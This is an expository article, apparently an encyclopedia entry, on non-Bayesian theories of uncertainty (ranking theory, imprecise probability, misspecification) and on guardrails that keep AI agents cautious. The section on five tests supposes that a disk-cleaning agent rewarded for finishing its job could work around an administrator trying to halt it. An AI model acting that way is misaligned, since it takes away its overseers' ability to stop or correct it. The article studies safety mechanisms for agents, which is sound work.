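# Non-Bayesian theories of uncertainty and their use in advanced AI agents

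## Bayesian belief and what an AI agent needs from it

Non-Bayesian theories of uncertainty are formal accounts of belief that drop some part of the Bayesian account. A Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to every proposition it considers, revises those probabilities by one fixed rule when evidence arrives, and chooses the act with the best average result. The best-known alternatives are ranking theory, which grades how firmly an agent disbelieves a proposition; belief functions, which put weights of evidence on sets of possibilities; possibility theory, which rates an event by its most possible outcome; and imprecise probability, which replaces the single distribution with a set of them. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, dates the flourishing of these theories to the 1970s and attributes it partly to artificial intelligence researchers, who wanted measures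 of uncertainty that a machine could compute.

AI agents now work for long stretches with little supervision, so the old debate about how to represent uncertainty has practical importance. If how an agent handles uncertainty affects how cautious it is or how readily it accepts correction, then the choice of formalism is partly a safety decision. Any argument for a non-Bayesian formalism has to start from what a Bayesian agent already does well.

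### A worked example

Suppose a software agent that frees disk space on a company's server finds a large folder of what look like temporary files. The agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the proposition that somebody still needs the folder. This probability is a degree of belief, or credence, which measures how strongly the agent expects the proposition to be true, whether or not anyone has counted how often such folders are needed. Bayesians require credences to obey the laws of probability: no credence is negative, the credences in all the separate possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

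The agent can check an access log to see whether anyone opened the folder this week. It assigns an opening probability 0.6 if somebody needs the folder and 0.1 if nobody does, since people sometimes click on a folder by accident. Together with its prior credence that somebody needs the folder, these numbers fix its credence in each of the four combinations of needed or not needed and opened or not opened.

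| Possibility | Before the log | After a log with no opening |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, opened this week | 0.12 | 0 |
| Needed, not opened | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Not needed, opened this week | 0.08 | 0 |
| Not needed, not opened | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The credences in the middle column are the agent's prior, the distribution it starts from. The right-hand column follows by conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for learning. If E is everything the agent has just learned, and E had a probability above zero, then for every proposition A

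P_new(A) = P(A and E) / P(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. The first sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and the second multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Here the remaining probabilities, 0.08 and 0.72, sum to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.10 and 0.90. Their ratio stays at 1 to 9 because the evidence is true in both cases. If the log had shown an opening, the same arithmetic would have raised the probability that somebody needs the folder to 0.12/0.20, or 0.6.

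To act, the agent also needs utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is. Let deleting a useless folder be worth 10, deleting a needed one −50, and leaving the folder alone 0. The expected utility of an act, in the standard form that Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, sets out, weights the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that produces it:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(act, state).

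Before the agent reads the log, deleting the folder has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the agent leaves it alone. If the log shows that nobody opened the folder, the expected utility rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the agent deletes it. A plain Bayesian agent is therefore already cautious in one sense, without a new theory of uncertainty. It held off at a 20 percent chance of harm because the harm was large.

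### Why many hold that belief must take this form

One argument that credences should obey the probability axioms starts from bets. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which sum to more than 1, and will pay up to $100 times its credence for a bet that returns $100 if it wins. It pays $75 for the bet on A and $30 for the bet on not-A, collects $100 whichever is true, and so loses $5 for certain. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the general theorem that any betting rates that break the probability axioms permit a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that, with suitable limits on the bets, rates that obey the axioms permit none. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument to learning, showing that an agent that plans to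 revise its credences in any way other than conditionalization exposes itself to a sure loss over time. Gallow (2019) points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that this extension needs substantial assumptions about what evidence might turn up.

The main premise of the Dutch book argument is that a credence fixes one price at which the agent will take either side of a bet. Critics reply that an agent can refuse to bet, and that incoherent credences would also allow a sure gain if the bookmaker reversed the bets. Refusal is a weaker reply for an agent that must choose at every step, since doing nothing is then one of its choices. The assumption of a single price looks more vulnerable, because if an agent may buy a bet only at a low price and sell it only at a higher one, the argument no longer requires its credence to be a single number. Smith in 1961 and Walley in 1991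 used this looser link between belief and betting to defend credences that are not single numbers.

Cox's theorem, which Richard Cox published in 1946, does without bets. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, lays out its requirements one by one. The plausibility of a proposition is a single real number. It respects ordinary logic. The plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A, and the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B, through some continuous and strictly increasing function F. Now take three propositions. Grouping them as (A and B) and C, or as A and (B and C), cannot make a difference, so

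F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z),

and every function of the required kind that satisfies this equation is multiplication on some other scale. The product rule of probability follows, and after more work so does the rule that P(not-A) = 1 − P(A).

The proof requires a dense supply of plausibility values, and Joseph Halpern built a counterexample for finite domains where that requirement fails. It also requires F to be strictly increasing. Otherwise F could be the minimum of x and y, which gives a system that is not probability. But the schools divide over the premise that a single number can represent the plausibility of a proposition. Belief functions and possibility theory use two numbers per proposition, partly to represent ignorance.

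Glenn Shafer, who developed belief functions, gave the example of an agent that knows nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If it splits its credence equally between "life" and "no life", it gives life a probability of 1/2. If it splits its credence equally among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", it gives life a probability of 1/3, though it has learned nothing about Sirius. Van Horn answers that the second list includes the information that life needs planets, so the two numbers belong to different states of knowledge. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't determine which probability the agent should use. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many competing methods for choosing an ignorant prior and don't agree on which is right.

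Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms concern an agent's preferences among all possible acts, where an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Savage proved that if the agent's ranking of acts satisfies the axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists the axioms, and most of the dispute is about two of them. The first requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, so that any two acts are comparable and there are no cycles. The second is the sure-thing principle, under which, if two acts have the same outcome whenever an event E is false, that shared outcome must not affect which act the agent prefers.

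Savage illustrates the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Democrat won the next election, would also buy it if the Republican won, and concludes that he should buy now (reproduced in Baccelli and Hartmann's *The Sure-Thing Principle*, 2023). His reasoning is hard to dispute, but completeness is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes indifference, a judgement that two options are equally good, from indecision, where the agent has made no such judgement. Adding a small bonus to one option breaks a tie, but it may leave an undecided agent undecided. Savage also needs the agent to rank some very odd acts, such as one Thoma mentions that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

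### Belief, learning and action

The Bayesian account combines three things that a theory of uncertainty has to supply: a way to represent belief at a given moment, a rule for changing it, and a rule for choosing actions based on it. An agent can be Bayesian in one of these and not in another. In *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, Huber distinguishes the first two, separating the laws that credences obey at a time from the laws for revising them.

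Suppose the disk-cleaning agent uses a range of priors, from 0.1 to 0.4, for the probability that somebody needs the folder. It conditionalizes each prior on the log, which shows nobody opening the folder, and ends with a range from about 0.05 to 0.23. If it then judges deletion by the worst expected utility in that range, it gets about −3.7 and leaves the folder alone, whereas the Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.2 deleted it. Both agents learned by the same rule, but they differ in how they represent belief and how they choose.

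A non-Bayesian agent can also differ from a Bayesian one almost entirely in how it values acts. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs a vast class of computable environments and plans for the highest expected reward. Some of its hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of the future, so some probability is missing beyond that point. A common interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance. They keep the hypotheses and their weights but compute the value of acts with Choquet integrals, a tool from imprecise probability. The usual way of valuing acts is a special case of this method.

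### Unknown chances and missing hypotheses

The 0.2 in the example could have come from an audit in which 200 of 1,000 similar folders turned out to be needed, or it could be a guess. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, between risk, where the chances are known, and uncertainty, where the situation is too unlike others for statistics to help. From here on, Knightian uncertainty means uncertainty for which the agent has no grounds to choose one probability distribution. Knight may not have meant exactly that. Spohn finds no argument in Knight's text that such uncertainty must follow the probability axioms, but suspects that Knight thought of it as a kind of probability anyway because he had no other model.

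Daniel Ellsberg proposed the standard test of this distinction in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they pick the bet with the known chance of winning. No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Together the preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since within each choice the two bets pay the same if the marble is yellow. Researchers dispute how common the pattern is. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it as a habit of suspicion towards anyone who offers a bet, which a precise Bayesian model can accommodate.

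A different problem arises when the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth. The hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world to which the agent gives any weight. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in that class; when it fails, the agent is misspecified. Suppose the server has stopped recording access, so the log shows no openings no matter what people do, and the agent has no hypothesis for this. Although the log now carries no information about whether somebody needs the folder, the agent treats each week without openings as new, independent evidence. After five such weeks, correct conditionalization has lowered its credence that somebody needs the folder from 20 percent to about 0.4 percent.

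*Embedded Agency (2019)* notes that without realizability there are still bounds on how badly AIXI predicts, but the existing proofs that it acts well all need that assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* uses a version of it to get very strong results. Agents that belong to the universe they are predicting, and that give the true universe some weight, come to predict themselves and one another consistently. The paper calls this a very powerful assumption. An agent much smaller than its world will have trouble meeting it. The arguments from bets, from Cox and from Savage don't help here, because they concern whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are coherent, and a misspecified agent's can be perfectly coherent.

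### Five tests for a theory of uncertainty

What would a designer of safe agents want from a theory of uncertainty, Bayesian or otherwise? Five properties serve as tests.

One thing an agent needs from a theory of belief is a way to express ignorance. Its state of belief should differ between a 20 percent probability based on an audit and a 20 percent probability that is a guess. An agent that represents how little it knows has a reason to ask or gather evidence before it does something irreversible.

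An agent should be able to learn that a firm belief is false. If it has become certain that nobody needs the folder, for example, it should be able to change its mind when an employee complains. Designers want this because mistakes in training or early experience are likely, and later evidence can correct them only if the agent can still give up firm beliefs.

The broken log is a case where the agent needs to act tolerably even though its model is wrong. No designer can list every way the world might be, so there needs to be some limit on the harm an agent does when the truth lies outside its hypothesis class.

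An agent also needs to avoid being exploited over time, which extends the sure-loss argument from single bets to sequences of choices. If an agent will pay to switch from one plan to another and then pay again to switch back, anyone who controls the order of its options can drain its resources or steer its behavior. Bayesian agents have an advantage here, and an alternative that handles ignorance better may have to give up some of that advantage.

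The last test is whether the agent defers to human correction, including shutdown. Designers want this because some errors in an agent's beliefs or goals will survive every check before release, and people then need to be able to stop it. This test fits a comparison of theories of belief less well than the others do, because deference also depends on the agent's goals. If the disk-cleaning agent's utilities reward finishing the job, it could be exactly right about its own uncertainty and still work around an administrator who tries to halt it. A theory of uncertainty can change how much weight the agent gives to the chance that the administrator knows better, but its goals determine whether it cares about what the administrator considers right.

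## Where Bayesian updating fails and how Bayesians reply

Bayesian updating can fail in three ways that matter for an AI agent. The truth may lie outside the agent's hypothesis class, the agent may have no grounds for choosing one prior over another, or it may have assigned probability zero to something true. Bayesians have a reply to each problem, and some of these replies are good.

### A pattern outside the hypothesis class

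Suppose an agent watches a long series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the chance of heads, which it doesn't know, never changes. It starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After N flips with h heads, conditionalization gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(h + 1) / (N + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, and if the flips come from a biased coin, its estimate converges to the true bias. But suppose the flips follow a fixed pattern of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before.

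| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Prediction for the next flip | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Heads, 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Tails, 0.60 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | Heads, 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | Tails, 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | Heads, 0.67 | 32 tails |

At the end of each block, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to an outcome that won't occur in the next block. After flip 31, for example, it takes 11 tails to bring the probability back to 1/2. Because the blocks keep doubling, the agent favors the wrong outcome for about a third of every block.

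It also grows more confident. After 1,023 flips, its estimate of the chance of tails is 0.67, with a standard deviation of only 0.015. The next 1,024 flips all land heads, and the estimate falls to 0.33, more than 20 of those standard deviations away. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) makes the general point that more data can increase confidence in an incorrect model under misspecification.

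Some wrong hypothesis classes do much less damage. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the same agent settles on 1/2, which is the best any fixed bias can do. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the standard result that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior settles on the member of the hypothesis class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, meaning the one that predicts the data best on a logarithmic scale. Even then, the agent's error bars are unreliable, because their width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Jewson adds that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong model generally doesn't.

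Sometimes the posterior doesn't find the best of the agent's models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data by tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads they drew a random input between −1 and 1 and an output that was pure noise around zero, and on tails they set both to exactly zero. The agent's models were polynomials that assumed the same amount of noise at every input. The best of them was a flat line at zero, and the prior gave flat lines substantial weight. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex curves that predicted badly. The points lying exactly on the correct line caused this failure, and without them standard Bayesian inference did very well. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether this happens with real data.

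Safety often depends on things the agent never observes directly, such as whether anybody needs a folder, and the guarantees about these are weaker still. *Embedded Agency* says that without realizability, an agent can be badly wrong about hidden variables and about what causes what.

### Why an agent cannot model itself exactly

A designer who wants to ensure that the truth is in the hypothesis class faces a basic obstacle when the agent is part of the world it models. A complete model of that world would have to describe the agent in every detail, including the memory that holds the model. The agent's model of itself would then be as big as the agent, leaving no room to model anything else.

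A second difficulty arises when others predict an agent and respond to their predictions. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a person who maps the final route of an unfinished road, knowing that the builders will see the map and choose a different route to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. Similarly, a good predictor could offer an agent only the bets it is likely to lose.

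AIXI is uncomputable, so it falls outside its own hypothesis class of computable environments. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a variant that tries to explain its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They proved that for some sequences of actions, it fails to learn an environment in which each observation just copies the action before it. In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities sum to 1 also restores learning in deterministic environments. The result is therefore a reason for caution about self-modeling, but it doesn't show that such an agent would fail in practice.

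A more basic objection is that learning doesn't require exact simulation. An agent might be able to tell from a few easy cases which of two functions is labeling a set of graphs, even if both functions are too hard to compute in general. On this view, the difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class, so a single hypothesis can be very complex without making learning hard. Defenders of the original argument accept this but think such cases are contrived. They doubt that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe.

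The objection does show that a small agent can sometimes identify a truth it couldn't simulate. It might even have the correct laws of physics among its hypotheses. But to conditionalize, it must know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and it could only estimate this roughly for a description of the whole universe. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

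*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives one exact solution. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random where any definite answer would be false. The paper uses it to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies of Bayesian agents who reason about that class. Agents can then give positive probability to one another's true behavior. However, a program can only approximate such an oracle, with an error that is never known, and all the agents must share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, though they think it is sensible for an agent predicting itself. The construction shows that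 Bayesian self-knowledge is consistent, but it doesn't enable a small agent to hold a complete model of the world.

### Broader priors, slower updating and model checks

The simplest reply to the block sequence is to add the missing hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives the doubling pattern a prior of 1 in 1,000 and assigns the remaining probability to its coin model. The first 15 flips have a probability of 1 in 48,048 under the coin model and 1 under the doubling pattern. After conditionalizing on those flips, the agent gives the doubling pattern a probability of 98 percent.

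If a prior gives weight π(h) to any hypothesis h, the agent's probability for any evidence e is at least π(h) × h(e). The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)), however long the sequence. The Solomonoff prior gives weight to every program, halving the weight with each extra bit of length. An agent with this prior predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But the prior is uncomputable, and an agent that predicts well can still act badly.

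The disk-cleaning agent with the broken access log shows the difference. If the agent gives a prior of 1 percent to the hypothesis that the log always shows no openings, its credence that somebody needs the folder is still only 0.8 percent after five weeks. Eventually, so many weeks without a recorded opening become better evidence of a broken log than of a useless folder, and the credence climbs back towards 20 percent. But the broader prior corrects the belief far too late to affect the decision. With the utilities used earlier, the agent would delete the folder after the first week, and it would take 57 weeks for the credence to rise enough that the agent would leave the folder alone again.

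A different remedy slows the updating down. In what statisticians call generalized Bayes, the agent raises the likelihood to a power w, known as the learning rate, before it multiplies by the prior:

new weight of h ∝ prior weight of h × (probability of the evidence given h)^w.

Ordinary conditionalization has w = 1, and a smaller w gives the evidence less influence. Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, which learns w from the data. In one of their polynomial examples it set w to about 0.4, and the bad predictions largely disappeared. Choosing w by ordinary Bayesian means worked much less well, so the improvement depended on a method outside Bayes' rule. Lowering w would also do little about the broken log. With w = 0.4, five silent weeks would lower the agent's credence to about 5 percent instead of 0.4 percent, and it would keep falling.

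Bayesians can also test a model against data before they trust it. A single folder wouldn't reveal the fault, since the agent's original model gives five weeks with no recorded opens a probability of 47 percent. But the model also gives any one folder a 20 percent chance of being opened in a given week. For 50 similar folders, treated as independent, the probability that nobody opens any of them in a given week is about 1 in 70,000, so a check across folders would expose the broken log within a week. Jewson describes a related practice, sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst reruns the inference with slightly different models to see whether the conclusion changes.

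Of these replies, model checking seems the most useful for a deployed agent, because it can reveal an error that none of the agent's hypotheses describes. It still depends on someone choosing the right data to check. After a failed check, the agent has to invent new hypotheses and decide how much weight to give them, and conditionalization provides no rule for doing either.

### Ignorance and the cube factory

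Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 meter, and the agent knows nothing else about them. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a meter? If the agent spreads its credence evenly over side lengths, the answer is 1/2. If it spreads its credence evenly over volumes, the answer is 1/8, because a cube with a side of half a meter has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic meter. An even spread over face areas gives 1/4.

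This puzzle, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is harder to dismiss than Shafer's example of life around Sirius. Van Horn could answer Shafer's example by saying that the two lists of possibilities carried different information, but the descriptions in van Fraassen's puzzle are equivalent, because anyone who knows the side knows the volume. "Spread your credence evenly" is therefore an incomplete instruction.

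One reply, in the spirit of the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to look for a prior that doesn't depend on the description. An even spread over the logarithm of the side meets this requirement, because it is also an even spread over the logarithm of the volume. But the agent must then make another arbitrary choice, the size of the smallest possible cube. The probability is 0.85 if that cube has a side of 1 centimeter, and 0.90 if it has a side of 1 millimeter.

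Bayesians can also point out that the choice of prior matters less as the agent measures more cubes. This reply is strong if the agent can easily gather data, but weak if it has to act first. With imprecise probability, the agent keeps many priors at once, although the widest sets of priors can prevent it from learning at all.

Hierarchical models can partly represent ignorance with a single prior. They put a distribution over an unknown frequency, here the share of folders that people need. An agent that has seen an audit of 1,000 folders, 200 of them needed, might have a distribution concentrated near 0.2. An agent that is guessing might have a much wider distribution with the same average, as if it had seen five folders, one of them needed. If the next folder is needed, the first agent's estimate rises to 0.201 and the second's to 0.33.

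So a Bayesian agent can distinguish an audit from a guess, and the guessing agent has more to gain from asking. This largely answers the complaint that a single distribution can't express ignorance. But if both agents must decide without further evidence, they assign the same expected utility to deletion. The designer also still has to choose the distribution over frequencies, and the cube factory shows that there may be no neutral way to do so.

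### Probability zero

If an agent gives a hypothesis H a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. For any evidence E with positive probability,

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

If the evidence had probability zero, Bayes' rule becomes 0/0 and gives no answer. *Embedded Agency* points out that the same problem affects an agent's own choices, since an agent that is certain it won't take some action can't use conditional probability to work out what that action would lead to.

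Bayesian updating can raise a tiny probability, but not a probability of zero. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's credence that somebody needs the folder is one in a million, and that an employee's complaint is 100 times as likely if somebody does than if nobody does. Three independent complaints would raise the credence to about 50 percent. If the credence started at zero, it would still be zero after three thousand complaints.

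Bayesians usually reply that an agent should assign probability zero only to logical impossibilities, advice that the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule. An agent can follow this rule when it has finitely or countably many hypotheses, but it can't give positive probability to every point on a continuous scale. The rule also doesn't help with hypotheses that the agent has never formulated.

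Conditionalization also creates certainties. After the agent learns E, its probability for E is 1, and later evidence can't lower it. If the agent recorded "nobody needs this folder" because it read that in a manager's note, it would stay certain of this even after learning that the note was about a different folder. It should have recorded only that the note contained that claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that takes this precaution by storing most of its sources as claims that somebody made and assigning a separate probability to the truth of each claim. This protects the agent from false sources, but it still couldn't correct a false observation that it had recorded as fact.

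### Cautious Bayesian agents

An agent can also keep ordinary Bayesian beliefs and use them more carefully. In a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio describes a robot facing two doors, with two theories that fit its data equally well. Under the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. If the robot picks one theory at random and acts on it, it has a 25 percent chance of killing people. If it considers both theories, it goes right, because no one dies that way under either theory.

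Averaging over the theories is enough in that case. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and those ranked above it. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has four theories about a folder.

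| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Old backups | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Files a running program uses | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Legal records | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is 0.07, so a rule that blocks anything above 0.10 would allow the deletion. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the top two theories and also allows the deletion. With α = 0.05, it keeps the third theory too, puts the risk at 0.50 and blocks the deletion.

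The guarantee depends on p, the prior probability of the true theory. If α is below δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, however long the agent runs. This holds because evidence generated by the true theory rarely counts heavily against it. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ × p is at most δ, so it usually stays in the set. If p is zero, no choice of α gives a guarantee.

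Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. The agent chose among 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, one of which was true, so a guarantee with 95 percent confidence would need an α below 0.00005. The theorem holds, but with α so close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action in this test. The machine often exploded when α was close to 1. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

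In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply a similar idea to an agent's whole plan. Their agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined posterior probability reaches a threshold β, then follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human, and does so more often when the mentor might do much better.

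The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, consider a doctored world-model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model before the event, so its posterior stays in a fixed ratio c to that of the true model. If β is high enough, the doctored model is always in the agent's set, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks something else or asks the mentor. Where w is the prior probability of the true world, the agent never causes the event for the first time with probability at least

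1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

The designers don't need to describe the event or know that it is bad. But if w and c are both 1 in 1,000, the agent can ignore at most one hundred-millionth of its posterior for 99 percent confidence. Cohen and Hutter note that having the agent follow the mentor for a long time first would raise w. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events, for the same reason it avoids bad ones, and it asks the mentor less often over time.

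Their theorem assumes that the agent's hypothesis class contains the true world and that a similar class of policies contains the mentor's policy. They consider the first assumption harmless if the class includes every world that a program can approximate, but they say the agent is tractable only when the class is very simple. A practical agent would therefore again face the problem of a class that omits the truth. The guardrail has the same weakness. When its data are independent samples and none of its theories is true, the posterior moves towards the theories closest to the truth. A theory can be closest because it predicts ordinary days well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

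Bengio and colleagues' 2026 proposal addresses this by making a narrower claim. They aim to show that training is unlikely to produce a system that is dangerous as judged by the Bayesian posterior, but they leave open whether that posterior reflects the real hazards. A system could meet this standard perfectly and still approve the deletion if nothing in its data suggested that the access log was broken.

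## Ranking theory and the revision of firm beliefs

A Bayesian agent that assigns a proposition probability 1 can never abandon it, yet people often give up firm beliefs. The standard account of how they should do so is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM covers a single change of belief but doesn't determine how to make the next one. Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking theory in the 1980s to solve this problem.

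### Revising once

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences the agent takes to be true, with no degrees of belief. The set includes everything that follows logically from its members, and it can change in three ways. In expansion, the agent adds a sentence that doesn't contradict its beliefs, along with whatever now follows. In contraction, it gives up a sentence without putting anything in its place. In revision, it accepts a sentence that may contradict its beliefs and drops enough of its old beliefs to stay consistent. Revising by A amounts to contracting by not-A and then expanding by A.

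Contraction is the hard step because logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to drop. An agent that believes A and "if A then B" also believes B, so to give up B it must drop one of the other two. AGM therefore adds an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to lose them. If A implies B, then B is at least as entrenched as A, because losing B means losing A too. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. To revise by new information C, the agent keeps every belief more entrenched than not-C, adds C, and draws the consequences.

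Huber illustrates this in *Ranking Theory* with a woman called Sophia. She expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and she also believes that forecasts are never wrong. Her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched, and her belief about forecasts is the most entrenched. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days. She can't keep believing both that forecasts are never wrong and that Wednesday will be sunny, so she gives up her belief about Wednesday, which is less entrenched.

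### The second revision

Tuesday is sunny, so Sophia must conclude either that forecasts are sometimes wrong or that she misheard this one. The entrenchment ordering should determine which, but AGM revision on Monday produced a new set of beliefs without a new ordering. Spohn's *Ranks AGM Style* argues that a theory doesn't deserve to be called a theory of belief revision until it solves this problem.

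Probability theory has a similar gap. Popper measures, which extend ordinary probability, define probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, so they let an agent recover from a false certainty. But as Huber points out, updating a Popper measure produces an ordinary probability function, which the agent can't update on another event of probability zero.

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed rules for how an agent should revise its ordering of possibilities by implausibility. When the agent learns A, the order among the possibilities where A is true should stay the same, and so should the order among those where A is false. No possibility where A is true should become less plausible relative to one where A is false.

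Darwiche and Pearl's rules are reasonable but too permissive. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent thinks a folder most plausibly holds temporary files, less plausibly backups, and least plausibly legal records. It then learns that somebody needs the folder, which fits only backups or legal records. Natural revision moves only the more plausible of these two to the top, giving the order backups, temporary files, legal records. Lexicographic revision moves both above temporary files, giving backups, legal records, temporary files. Both methods obey the rules. But if the agent next learns that the folder doesn't hold backups, it will believe under natural revision that the files are temporary, and under lexicographic revision that they are legal records. An ordering of possibilities doesn't contain enough information to choose between the methods.

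### Ranks and the update rule

Spohn's solution is to replace the ordering with numbers. A negative ranking function κ gives each proposition a grade of disbelief from 0 to infinity. If W is the set of all possibilities and ∅ the empty set, the function must satisfy

κ(W) = 0, κ(∅) = ∞, and κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B)).

A rank of 0 means only that the agent doesn't disbelieve the proposition. The agent believes A when it disbelieves not-A, that is, when κ(not-A) is above 0. If A and not-A both have rank 0, it suspends judgment. Under the third condition, the agent disbelieves a proposition only as much as the least disbelieved possibility in it. Conditional ranks come from subtraction, provided κ(A) is finite:

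κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

In other words, the disbelief in "A and B" is the disbelief in A plus the disbelief in B given A.

Suppose the ranks are 0 for temporary files, 2 for backups and 5 for legal records. The proposition that somebody needs the folder then has rank 2, the smaller of 2 and 5, so the agent believes that nobody needs it. Given that somebody needs it, backups have rank 0 and legal records have rank 3.

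Evidence arrives with a firmness n, which depends on how far the agent trusts its source. When the agent comes to accept A with firmness n, Spohn's rule sets

κ_new(B) = min(κ(B|A), κ(B|not-A) + n).

When an agent comes to believe A with firmness n, the possibilities where A is true move down together until the lowest has rank 0, and those where A is false move together until the lowest has rank n. Suppose an employee complains that somebody needs the folder, and the agent accepts this with firmness 4. Later the employee explains that the complaint was about a different folder, and the agent goes back to believing, with firmness 2, that nobody needs this one.

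| Contents of the folder | Before | After the complaint | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Backups | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Legal records | 5 | 3 | 5 |

After the complaint, the agent believes that the folder holds backups. The retraction restores the original ranks exactly, because neither change altered the gap of 3 between the ranks of backups and legal records.

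The firmness also determines the choice between the two methods of revision. If the agent learns after the complaint that the folder doesn't hold backups, it believes that the folder holds legal records, because legal records have rank 3 and temporary files have rank 4. If it had accepted the complaint with a firmness of only 1, it would have gone back to believing that the folder holds temporary files, and with a firmness of 3 it would have suspended judgment between the two.

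Ranking theory also answers the question about Sophia. The next table uses Huber's numbers, where positive values show how firmly a proposition is believed and negative values show how firmly it is disbelieved.

| Proposition | At first | After Monday's forecast | After Tuesday's sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Tuesday | 5 | 7 | −13 |
| Sun on Wednesday | 1 | −7 | 1 |
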